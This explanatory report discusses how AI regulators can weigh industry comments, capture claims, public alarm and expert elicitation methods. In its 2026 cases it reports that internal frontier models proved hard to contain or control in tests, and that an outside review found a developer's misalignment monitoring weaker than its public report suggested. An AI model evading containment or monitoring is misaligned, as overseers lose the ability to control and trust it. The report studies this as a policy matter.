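Commenters of every type cited their own work, and about 56% of the 779 organisations did so at least once. But 38 organisations made 55% of the 3,817 self-citations. They were 13 civil society organisations, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade associations, so heavy self-citation was concentrated in a few organisations and was not specific to industry. An organisation that has done relevant research can reasonably cite it, but an agency should not count the citation as independent support.

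When businesses cited their own research papers, 64% were *preprints*, meaning papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Tran and colleagues call this comparison exploratory. Across all commenters, 42% of the research articles cited were preprints, as one would expect in a field where findings go out of date quickly.

To interpret their results, Tran and colleagues distinguish *honest brokers*, who widen a policymaker's range of options, from *issue advocates*, who argue for one option. They class civil society organisations as honest brokers because these cite many kinds of source. This goes beyond their evidence, because the study did not look at what each citation was for. A campaign group could cite 50 articles, 20 laws and 30 government reports in support of the same demand.

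The counts do not measure influence either. Many of the consultations had not led to a rule, so there was no outcome to compare with the comments. A company might also persuade officials in private meetings, through the press or in testimony to Congress. A developer's most valuable evidence may be an unpublished test result, which an agency might take very seriously even though it adds nothing to the citation count. The study therefore weakens the case for one version of information capture, in which companies overwhelm agencies with references, but does not show whether companies influence AI rules in other ways.

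### Two accounts of how firms distort the evidence

*Capture* means regulation that serves the regulated industry, or some firms in it, against the public interest. Critics of the AI industry make two different accusations of capture.

One risk is that companies play down harm to delay regulation, as tobacco and fossil fuel companies did. Casper and colleagues point to *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, in which 17 researchers asked for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt highly committal policies. Five of the researchers had commercial affiliations that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. A later update disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations but still did not name them.

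Industry money also reaches researchers outside companies. *Smokescreen* (Hiscott, 2025) cites a study of a few prestigious universities in which 88% of AI faculty had at some point worked for or been funded by large technology companies. This measure is broad enough to include a small grant from many years ago. It shows that unconnected experts are scarce, but not how far the connections changed anyone's findings. Asking for more evidence does not prove bad faith either. Casper and colleagues quote similar arguments from the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and warn against treating everyone who makes them as a single camp.

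The second accusation is that leading companies exaggerate the danger. Hiscott describes a "cynical interpretation" in which they present themselves as the only people able to manage the risk, so that regulators rely on them for guidance and give them more control over their own oversight. A related suspicion is that they want expensive rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply. A $5 million safety test, for example, would burden a start-up far more than a company with billions in revenue. This motive is weaker if the rule applies only to the largest developers, so an agency should check whom a proposal would cover.

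Both accusations could be true of the same company, which might exaggerate the dangers of AI in general while minimising the faults of its own product. But nobody can test an accusation of capture if a firm's warnings and its reassurances both count as proof of it, so each accusation needs to be tied to a different prediction. A firm that plays down harm would be expected to dispute the evidence and resist binding rules. A firm that exaggerates harm to hurt its rivals would be expected to support rules that are harder for them to meet than for itself.

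The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013), set a demanding test for proving capture. The accuser must first say what the public interest requires, in terms that others can dispute, and then show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest. The accuser must also provide evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it. Showing that an industry likes a rule does not meet the test, because the industry's comments may have been correct.

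### Three cases from 2026

Anthropic often warns that AI could cause a catastrophe, so critics suspect it of the second kind of distortion. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in the US Congress. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026) that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would not have required evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

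The bill's terms are fairly light, which counts against the explanation that Anthropic was exaggerating the danger to burden its rivals, since that aim would call for demanding requirements. The terms fit better with companies wanting control over their own oversight. A standard of imminent catastrophic risk would be especially hard to meet for a speculative harm claim, because the government would rarely have direct evidence. But a company that sincerely wanted a federal law, and believed that only a modest one could pass, might have written the same bill. Under Carpenter's test, the draft is evidence that Anthropic acted to influence policy, but it does not show that policy changed or that the competing bill was closer to the public interest.

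Employees' interests can differ from their company's. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. In internal tests, these models had been hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others said training should stop.

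A call by a developer's employees to stop development looks like testimony against interest, since stopping would cost the developer revenue and the employees could lose money and their jobs. It is much harder to explain as marketing than a general statement that AI is powerful. However, people who worry about AI may be more likely to join a company known for its safety work, and some would then express fears whatever the tests found. The number of worried employees is also weak evidence by itself if they are all reacting to the same internal tests. Their concern is a good reason for an agency to ask for the results of those tests, which would be stronger evidence than the employees' opinions.

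Anthropic has also made the reassuring claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from *misalignment* (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the argument in its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

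That last doubt makes the original claim much weaker evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agency thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods would rate the risk "low" 95% of the time if it is low and 80% of the time if it is high. A "low" rating then reduces the 20% chance only to about 17%. METR's agreement is better evidence because METR reached it partly on other grounds, but those grounds will weaken as the models become more capable.

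METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, and these made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. One would expect the public evidence to look more favourable when a company chooses what to publish, although companies can have good reasons for withholding such examples. The review does not establish that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone, and the company did let an outside group see the material and criticise it.

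### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is to make commenters disclose their interests, including funding, shareholdings and paid work for companies that the rule would affect. Readers of the article by 17 researchers could then have taken the five commercial affiliations into account. But in an experiment on expert advice, Chung and Harbaugh found that disclosing experts' incentives can improve communication but does not necessarily make their advice unbiased. Readers must still decide how much to discount the advice, and they could discount it too much. A regulator that dismissed every researcher with an industry connection would lose the advice of many people who understand the technology.

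Access to the underlying data helps more, because it lets an agency check statements it would otherwise have to take on trust. The agency can ask for the full set of test results, the methods, and a list of tests that the company began but did not report. That list would help the agency interpret what a company's submission leaves out. Some of the material will contain trade secrets or information that could help someone build a weapon, so the agency needs secure ways to handle it and staff who can understand it. Companies may also avoid tests that might produce embarrassing results, so a duty to disclose works best together with a duty to test.

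Outside reviewers can supply expertise that an agency lacks, and can examine sensitive material without publishing it. METR's review illustrates how much they can add. But a reviewer who depends on a company's permission may hesitate to criticise it, and the company can limit what the reviewer sees. An agency can reduce both problems by choosing the reviewer and giving them a legal right of access, though the reviewer can still assess only the evidence that exists.

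Groups without money need a different kind of help. In 1968 the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises on agency procedure, recommended a "People's Counsel" to represent the poor when agencies made rules that substantially affected them. The Center for Progressive Reform, which recounts the proposal, notes that taking part effectively can require costly legal arguments and technical analysis. An AI regulator could pay for groups representing patients, workers or small businesses to hire their own analysts. It would then have to decide which groups deserve the money, and might favour those that agree with it. The groups would still be interested parties, and the regulator would also have to arrange for their analysts to have access to any unreleased model.

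## How do vivid events and public alarm distort the judgement of risk?

An agency can misjudge a risk even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Its staff, like everyone else, find some harms easier to picture than others, and they hear most about the harms that already alarm people.

### Judging frequency by ease of recall

Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed in *Availability* that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. This shortcut, which they called *availability*, usually works because common things are easier to remember. But examples can also be memorable for other reasons, such as fame. In one experiment, people listened to a list of 39 names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men. Of the 99 people who then judged whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

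For *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people to estimate how many Americans died each year from 40 causes. They first told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 a year. The table gives some of that group's average answers (geometric means, which extreme answers distort less than ordinary averages).

| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
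|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Suicide | 24,600 | 6,675 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people overestimated how often most rare causes of death occurred and underestimated common ones. People also misjudged causes that were about equally common, believing that tornadoes killed five times as many people as lightning when lightning killed slightly more. The researchers suspected that news coverage was partly responsible. The local newspaper reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, although suicide was more common.

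Warning people about the bias did not help. In a later experiment, Lichtenstein and colleagues showed people earlier wrong answers, explained the likely causes of the errors and asked for better answers. About 54% of the new answers were closer to the truth, compared with 52% among people who received no explanation.

The link between news coverage and people's estimates of risk is less secure than textbooks suggest. *The perception of dramatic risks* (Pachur, 2024) compared the 1978 data with later German and Swiss studies. The media over-reported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but people reliably overestimated such deaths only in the 1978 data. In every study, people's estimates were predicted by how many cases they could recall among people they knew. An agency should therefore not assume that the public believes whatever is in the news. However, these studies covered familiar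 causes of death. Few people know anyone harmed by a new AI system, so they may have little except the news to go on.

### How an alarm feeds itself

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how a worry can spread with little new evidence. In an *availability cascade*, people who voice a fear make the danger seem more plausible to others, who then voice the same fear.

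Public alarm usually begins with a striking event or claim, which campaigners, companies or officials may publicise for their own purposes. People who know little about the risk treat other people's alarm as evidence of danger. Some who have doubts keep quiet, or join in, because they don't want to seem callous, so the next person hears a more one-sided discussion. News organisations that stop to check the story fall behind their rivals, and politicians come under pressure to act.

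A simple model shows how widespread alarm can rest on little evidence. Suppose a chemical is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each person has a private hint that is right two times in three. People speak in turn. If the first two say the chemical is dangerous, the third should agree even if their own hint says it is safe, because two hints outweigh one. Everyone after that should agree for the same reason. A thousand people may call the chemical dangerous, but their statements together are only four times as likely if it is dangerous as if it is safe, the same ratio as for the first two statements alone. If the chemical is safe, there is a one in nine chance that the first two people are both wrong and start a false alarm.

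One of Kuran and Sunstein's cases is Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples to keep them on the tree longer. In January 1989 its manufacturer, Uniroyal, was halfway through a study on rodents. The study had found no increase in tumours from moderate amounts of Alar, but it had found one from high doses of UDMH, a carcinogen that makes up about 1% of Alar. From these interim results the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated that about one exposed preschool child in 4,200 would develop cancer by the age of six. The television programme *60 Minutes* presented the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones. One caller asked whether to pour apple juice down the drain or take it to a toxic waste dump, and many schools stopped serving apples.

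The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) put the risk from Alar at one in 111,000, but by then demand for apples had fallen sharply. Kuran and Sunstein argue that no official wanted to tell worried parents to wait for more research. Uniroyal agreed to stop selling Alar in the United States that year, and the apple industry in Washington State lost at least $125 million in six months. The EPA later lowered its estimate to one in 250,000, and a United Nations panel concluded that Alar was not dangerous to people.

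Not everyone accepts this account. Kuran and Sunstein acknowledge a 1998 article in which David Rall and Philip Landrigan maintained that the Alar episode rested on solid science. The EPA's final figure was about a sixtieth of the environmental group's, which would still reduce the group's forecast of 4,700 to 6,200 childhood cancers only to roughly 80 to 100. Many parents would think that too many for the sake of better-looking apples. Kuran and Sunstein also chose their cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases cannot show how often cascades lead to mistakes.

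They accept that a cascade can also draw attention to a serious danger that governments have neglected. An agency that recognises a cascade can conclude that the amount of alarm is weak evidence, but not that the danger is small.

### Strong feelings and detailed stories

When a harm is frightening, people may hardly consider how likely it is. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) gave this tendency its name. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2011) describes an experiment in which people said how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the cancer was described vividly, they offered about the same amount even if the risk was ten times greater. In another experiment, people demanded the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful electric shock as to accept a certain one. Regulators may therefore learn almost nothing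 from the strength of a reaction to an AI harm about whether people think its probability is 1% or 100%.

Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) summarised research on which hazards frighten people most. People feel more dread about a hazard if they cannot control it, did not choose it, and think it could kill many people at once. The more dread they feel, the more they want strict regulation. Experts' risk ratings of the same hazards followed expected yearly deaths much more closely than the public's did.

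Detail can also make a harm seem likelier. At a forecasting congress in Istanbul in 1982, one group of participants, most of them professional analysts, estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland together with such a suspension. The average answers were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. This is a *conjunction error*, because two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone:

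probability of both = probability of suspension × probability of invasion, given suspension

The last term is at most 1, so including the invasion cannot raise the probability. But the invasion gave a reason for the suspension, which made a better story.

Adding detail to an AI scenario can make it more convincing even though it makes the scenario less probable. Suppose a scenario has five steps, each with an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have. The probability of the whole scenario is 33%, and two more steps of the same kind reduce it to 21%. An agency can also make the opposite mistake by rejecting a claim because one detailed scenario is improbable, when many other routes could lead to the same harm.

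### Harms that too few people think of

The largest errors that Lichtenstein and colleagues recorded were underestimates. The group whose answers appear in the table did not overestimate any cause by more than about 1,500 deaths a year, but it underestimated deaths from heart disease by more than 700,000. An agency that corrected only for panic would have missed these larger errors.

Public attention can show the same pattern. In the late 1970s Americans became alarmed about Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical waste dump. Kuran and Sunstein point out that poor diet and lack of exercise, which by a later estimate were killing about 300,000 Americans a year, received almost no attention as national problems then. Sunstein notes that probability neglect can also lead people to treat a risk as if it did not exist, even when the chance of harm over a lifetime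 is far from trivial.

Gradual AI harms are easy to overlook. If companies hire slightly fewer junior writers each year, there is no single event for the news to report, and most of the people affected will never know that they would otherwise have had a job. Nobody can remember a harm without precedent, which should make such harms seem unlikely, but films have given most people a vivid picture of machines turning on their makers. People might worry much less about a loss of control that looked nothing like the films, such as officials gradually ceasing to check an AI system's decisions.

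Lack of attention to a risk is a reason for the agency to ask whether anyone has looked for the harm, and to commission a measurement if nobody has. It is not evidence of danger, since anyone can say that the risk they worry about is neglected.

### What public concern can tell an agency

Slovic held that the public could have good reasons to judge risks differently from experts. People may reasonably object more to a risk that someone else imposes on them than to an equal risk they choose, such as skiing. They may also care whether the damage can be undone and whether those who bear the risk share the benefits. A count of expected deaths leaves out these concerns, which apply to many uses of AI. For example, a person whose face appears in a fake sexual image did not choose the risk and may never be able to remove every copy.

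Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2006) argue in *Fear of Democracy*, a reply to Sunstein's work, that people judge risks partly by what accepting them would mean for the kind of society they want. Someone who values free markets has a reason to doubt an environmental danger that would justify restricting business, while someone who distrusts corporations has a reason to believe in it. On this view, insulating experts further from public opinion would remove errors but also take a dispute about values away from voters. But if values shape people's factual beliefs in this way, those beliefs are less reliable evidence of how probable a harm is.

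To estimate the probability of a harm, an agency should therefore count the independent observations in public comments, such as something a commenter saw, and not copies of a campaign letter. To decide whether the risk is acceptable, it has good reason to ask how many people object and why. A representative survey would be a better measure of how many people object than the number of comments, because the people who write in are not typical of the public.

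### Two alarms about AI

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey in which about 1,500 experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Many countries were about to hold elections, and people feared that *deepfakes*, realistic fake recordings or images made with AI, would mislead voters. People got a memorable example later that month, when New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary.

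Later findings were much less dramatic. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found no intent to deceive in half of the cases. Most of the deceptive ones would have cost little to imitate without AI, so AI added little risk. Meta reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation that fact-checkers rated on its platforms during major elections that year. Meta had an interest in a low figure, and neither count could include fakes that nobody recognised.

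The evidence suggests that the worst fears about deepfakes in the 2024 elections did not come true, but it does not measure how many votes deepfakes changed. Precautions may have helped, such as the February 2024 ruling by US regulators that existing limits on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. The figures are also weak evidence about later models, which produce better fakes. An agency that concentrated on elections could have missed the use of deepfakes in intimate-image abuse, which was already well documented.

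The second alarm followed a series of technology failures between 11 and 17 November 2026. The Associated Press report *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) lists failures at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency. The FAA's failure stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) reported that the disruptions had set off panic-buying.

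The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix and said that AI was not the cause. Microsoft sells AI products and did not explain what the fix was for, so its denial is not conclusive. But JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug and Apple blamed an internal update, both ordinary causes.

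Seven failures in a week can be a coincidence, even though they look connected. Suppose, with an invented figure, that such failures make the news twice a week on average and are independent. The chance of seven or more in any particular week is about 0.5%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 21%. Reporters already writing about outages are also more likely to cover a small one, such as the problem with signing in to Marriott's website.

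AI was indirectly connected to at least one of the failures. It had recently helped researchers find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and organisations hurried to install the fixes. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that this patching had caused the NSA's outage. In *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, Barmann (2026) expects more outages of this kind as AI finds more flaws. An agency that dismissed the whole alarm as panic would miss this mechanism. Agencies could test Barmann's prediction by requiring operators to report whether a rushed security patch preceded each major outage.

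### Procedures that help

Warnings about bias did little for the people Lichtenstein and colleagues tested, so an agency probably needs to change how it works. It could keep a standing list of risks and review all of them on a schedule, whatever is in the news. Kuran and Sunstein propose a similar US congressional committee that would rank risks and publicise cases where the government spends too much on one and too little on another. They expect lobbyists to target the committee, but hope that published comparisons would make special treatment harder to defend. Because the agency would review only the harms on its list, it should also regularly ask outsiders what is missing, particularly among slow or unfamiliar harms.

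Staff should write down a base rate, and an estimate for the harm in general, before they read any detailed scenario. The wording of the question also matters. In one experiment, 65% of students estimated that a higher percentage of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack than had had a heart attack at all. When students were asked instead how many men out of 100 fell into each group, only 25% made this mistake. When they also had to estimate first how many of the 100 were over 55, the share fell to 11%. Experts need these precautions too, because the forecasters in Istanbul made the same error and experts are often overconfident.

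A delay between an event and a permanent rule gives an agency time to find out what happened. In July 1996 TWA flight 800 crashed off New York, killing all 230 people on board, and many people suspected terrorism. A White House commission proposed extensive new security measures 45 days after it was created. Kuran and Sunstein criticise this haste, because none of the evidence pointed to a bomb or a missile and the measures would cost at least $400 million a year. The attacks of September 2001 complicate their example, because investigating the crash could show that terrorists had not caused it but could not show that terrorism was a minor threat to aircraft.

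Delay allows more damage if the harm is spreading quickly, so an agency may need temporary measures that expire unless it renews them. Public interest may also fade before a good rule is ready. An agency can reduce that risk by starting work before the public is alarmed. The EPA had begun drafting a law on hazardous waste dumps before Love Canal became national news, so Congress had work to build on when the public demanded action in 1980.

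## How can expert judgement be collected so that it can be checked?

When an agency has little direct evidence, it often asks experts how likely a harm is. Their answers are hard to check. If an expert puts the chance of an AI-assisted attack next year at 5% and no attack follows, the estimate may still have been too high, too low or about right. But an agency can record how it obtained the estimate and test the same experts on questions whose answers it knows. *Structured elicitation* means collecting experts' numerical judgements by a fixed procedure designed to reduce known errors.

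### What goes wrong in an ordinary meeting

Many panels work informally. An official invites some well-known people, they talk for a day, and somebody writes down a conclusion such as "the risk is small". The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses food risks for the European Union. Its *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014) uses mosquito spray to explain why such words cause trouble. Suppose "small" means 1% to 15% and "very small" means less than 1%. If one spraying leaves a "small" share of the insects alive, two may still leave a "small" share rather than a "very small" one. For example, if each spraying spares 15% of the insects, 2.25% survive both.

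Estimates given without a range can also mislead. Suppose the share that survives one spraying is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 4%, and is the same for a second spraying. Multiplying the best guess of 2% by itself gives 0.04% surviving both. The average over the whole range is higher, about 0.053%, because squaring gives the high values more influence. If the agency's limit were 0.05%, using the best guess would wrongly put the risk below it. Estimates of AI harm often also involve multiplying the probabilities of several uncertain steps, so an agency needs to know each expert's range as well as the best guess.

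People also stay too close to the first number they see, an error known as *anchoring*. In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974, a wheel of fortune stopped at either 10 or 65, and people then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. A chair who opens a meeting by quoting a published estimate may have a similar effect.

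Members may defer to the most senior person. If nine people follow the chair, the agency has collected only one independent judgement from ten people. The senior person is also not especially likely to be right. According to Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, experience, publications and peer recommendations are useful for finding experts but are very poor guides to who will judge well. Past performance on closely related questions is the best guide, but an agency rarely has a record of it.

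Most experts are also overconfident, meaning the truth falls outside their ranges more often than they expect. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, looked at 516 experts in 49 studies who had answered questions with known answers. Only 133 passed a simple test of whether the truth fell in each part of their ranges about as often as they had implied. Experts can fail this test by giving ranges that are too narrow or by always guessing too high.

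Finally, the choice of panel members may determine the result, and no procedure for questioning them can correct this afterwards. Suppose, with invented figures, that half the researchers in a field put a risk at 1% and the other half at 20%. A panel with six members from the lower group and three from the higher one has a mean estimate of 7.3% and a median of 1%. With three from the lower group and six from the higher one, the mean is 13.7% and the median is 20%.

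### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s as a substitute for meetings. The organisers write a questionnaire and test it on a few people. Each expert then answers alone and gives reasons. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the experts may revise their answers. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing much. The organisers average the final answers, giving each expert equal weight.

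Answers in a Delphi survey are anonymous, so nobody knows which came from a prominent figure, and experts can change their minds without embarrassment. The method also suits people who live far apart or do not share a language. However, EFSA points out that the organisers cannot see how much time and care the experts take, and that some experts commonly fail to reply.

The answers in a Delphi study usually move closer together, but this does not show that they have become more accurate, because experts without a strong view may drift towards the middle. The organisers should therefore publish the first-round answers along with the final ones, so readers can see how far people moved and whether they gave a reason.

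### The Sheffield framework

In the Sheffield framework, or SHELF, experts meet as a group led by a trained facilitator. It works best with about six to ten experts. The organisers send them a summary of the evidence and train them in stating probabilities. At the workshop, the experts discuss the evidence, then each privately writes down a judgement before hearing anyone else's.

Suppose experts are asked what share of novices would complete a laboratory task with a new AI model's help. Each expert first gives the lowest and highest plausible values, to avoid anchoring on a best guess. The expert then gives a median, the value they think the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall below, and splits the range on each side of it into two equally likely parts. An expert who answers 5%, 10% and 20% thinks the truth is equally likely to be below 5%, between 5% and 10%, between 10% and 20%, or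 above 20%. If they would rather bet on one of these ranges than another, they should change the numbers.

The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows all the curves to the group. The experts explain their differences and then try to agree on one curve. They can keep their own opinions, because the agreed curve is meant to describe what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to the discussion. The facilitator then reads out what the curve implies, such as a 3% chance that more than half of novices would succeed, and the group adjusts the curve if that seems wrong.

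In the Sheffield method, an expert who knows of an unpublished experiment can tell the others about it, and the facilitator can notice when two people have understood a question differently. But a forceful member can still sway the group, and the result depends heavily on the facilitator's skill. Outsiders can read the record and compare the private judgements with the final curve, but they get no score for the experts' accuracy. In 2014 EFSA found no published evidence of how well the method performed, partly because it uses no test questions.

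### IDEA and its four questions

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It grew out of requests from the Australian government for help with biosecurity decisions. Hemming and colleagues recommend about 10 to 20 participants, as varied as possible, although they expect little improvement beyond 6 to 12. The experts first investigate the question and answer it privately. At this stage they may consult anyone except one another. They then see everyone's answers under code names, discuss them and give a second private answer. The analyst combines the results. The discussion is meant to share evidence and clear up misunderstandings, and the experts don't have to agree.

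For a quantity, the expert answers four questions:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best estimate?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

Asking for the extremes first makes experts think about how they could be wrong before they settle on a best estimate. The fourth question is included because people asked for a 90% range tend to give one that is too narrow. They do better if they choose a range and then say how sure of it they are.

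Experts will state different levels of confidence, so the analyst stretches or shrinks the ranges to a common level:

new lower value = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper value = B + (U − B) × S/C

Here L, U and B are the expert's lowest, highest and best estimates, C is the expert's confidence, and S is the level the analyst wants. Suppose an expert expects 30,000 reports of AI-assisted fraud next year, with a range of 20,000 to 60,000, and is 60% confident in the range. For a 90% range, S/C is 1.5, and the new limits are 15,000 and 75,000. The conversion is rough, and the expert can correct the result in the second round. If the question is whether a single event will happen, IDEA leaves out the fourth question because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability.

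One panel estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one of the experts estimated 0.50 or less, but the remaining estimate was so high that the mean was 10.16. After a discussion, three experts changed their answers, including the one with the extreme estimate, and the mean fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14. Hemming and colleagues advise against deleting an extreme answer at the start unless it is clearly impossible, because the person who gave it may know something the others don't. They do not claim that this one example shows how well the method works.

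### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's *classical model*, published in 1991, weights experts by how well they do on *calibration questions*, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know but the experts do not. *Calibration* means agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. The experts work separately after a joint briefing. For each calibration question and each question the agency wants answered, they give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

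According to *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020), a good calibration question requires the same kind of knowledge as the agency's real questions and takes a similar form. It should be neither easy to guess nor so hard that no expert could form a view, and it should preferably be about the future. Studies usually use 10 to 15 such questions.

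**Statistical accuracy.** The three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. For an accurate expert, the truth should fall in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The analyst compares these shares with the actual ones:

statistic = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

N is the number of calibration questions, pᵢ is the expected share for each interval, and sᵢ is the share of true answers that fell in it. An interval with no answers adds nothing to the sum. The statistic is zero when the two sets of shares match exactly and grows as the match gets worse. The analyst uses a standard table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that an accurate expert would do at least this badly by chance. This probability, the *p-value*, is the expert's score for statistical accuracy, so a higher score is better.

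Suppose Expert A answers ten calibration questions. Two true answers fall below A's range, two fall above it, and the other six are split evenly on either side of A's middle value. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, and the statistic is

20 × (2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)) = 6.2

The p-value is about 0.10. All the true answers fall inside Expert B's ranges, half below the middle value and half above it, so the shares are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The statistic is 20 × 2 × 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or about 2.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.55.

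The test also detects experts whose estimates are consistently too high or too low. If all ten true answers fell within an expert's ranges but below the middle values, the statistic would be 16.0 and the p-value about 0.001.

A's score of 0.10 is lenient, given that A's 90% ranges contained the truth only six times in ten. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, simulated many experts with this degree of overconfidence. On ten questions, only 54% of them scored below 0.05, a common threshold for failing an expert. When Cooke paired such an expert with a perfectly calibrated one, the overconfident expert got the better score 14% of the time. With five questions, this rose to 24%. An agency that can find only a few calibration questions will therefore often score an overconfident expert above a well-calibrated one by chance.

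**Information.** An expert could score well on accuracy by giving very wide ranges, which would be of little use. The model therefore also measures how concentrated each expert's answers are:

information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

The pᵢ are again 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, and rᵢ is the fraction of the plausible range that the expert's i-th interval covers. The analyst sets the plausible range slightly wider than the panel's lowest and highest answers, and uses a logarithmic scale for quantities that could differ by factors of ten or more. Suppose the plausible range is 0 to 100. Expert A answers 35, 50 and 65, so the four intervals cover 0.35, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.35 of the range, and A's information score is 0.79. Expert B answers 20, 50 and 80 and scores 0.23. The analyst averages each expert's scores over all the calibration questions.

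**From scores to weights.** Each expert's weight is proportional to accuracy multiplied by information. If the information scores in the example are typical of the two experts, A gets 0.10 × 0.79, or about 0.08, and B gets 0.55 × 0.23, or about 0.13. A therefore has about 40% of the weight and B about 60%, because A's confident answers make up for much of A's inaccuracy. This is a reason to also set a cut-off and give no weight to experts whose accuracy score is below it. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined panel the best score on the calibration questions.

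Suppose A then gives a 20% probability that a year's losses from AI-assisted fraud will exceed some limit, and B gives 2%. The combined probability is 11% with equal weights, about 9% with the weights in the example, and 2% if the cut-off removes A.

The weights can depend heavily on which questions the organisers chose. Cooke reports a study with eight experts and 23 calibration questions. When the analyst left out one question at a time, the leading expert's weight ranged from 41% to 100%. An agency should also publish the result with equal weights, and check how much the weighted result changes when any one question is removed. It should decide in advance how to choose between the two results. Comparing them on the same questions that produced the weights favours the weighted result, and researchers disagree about how much weighting helps on new questions.

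### Different ways of combining the same answers

Even if an agency weights experts equally, it has to choose a rule for combining their answers. Suppose three experts put the probability of a harm at 0.1%, 1% and 20%. The table shows the combined probability under three rules, and how it changes if one expert gives a more extreme answer. To find the geometric mean of odds, the analyst converts the three probabilities to odds, multiplies them, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability.

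| Rule | 0.1%, 1%, 20% | 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 0.001%, 1%, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.0% | 17.0% | 7.0% |
| Median | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.3% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

The mean is the right answer if one of the experts is correct and the agency has no idea which. It also matches how agencies estimate expected harm. If the harm would kill 1,000 people, the three experts expect 1, 10 and 200 deaths, which average about 70, as a probability of 7.0% implies. The expert who said 20% may have noticed a route to harm that the others missed, and the mean gives weight to that possibility. But one badly mistaken or alarmist expert can determine the result.

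The median is much harder for one person to move, so it is useful if the agency suspects that someone is mistaken or exaggerating. For the same reason, it discards information. In this example, the highest answer could be 2% or 90% and the median would still be 1%.

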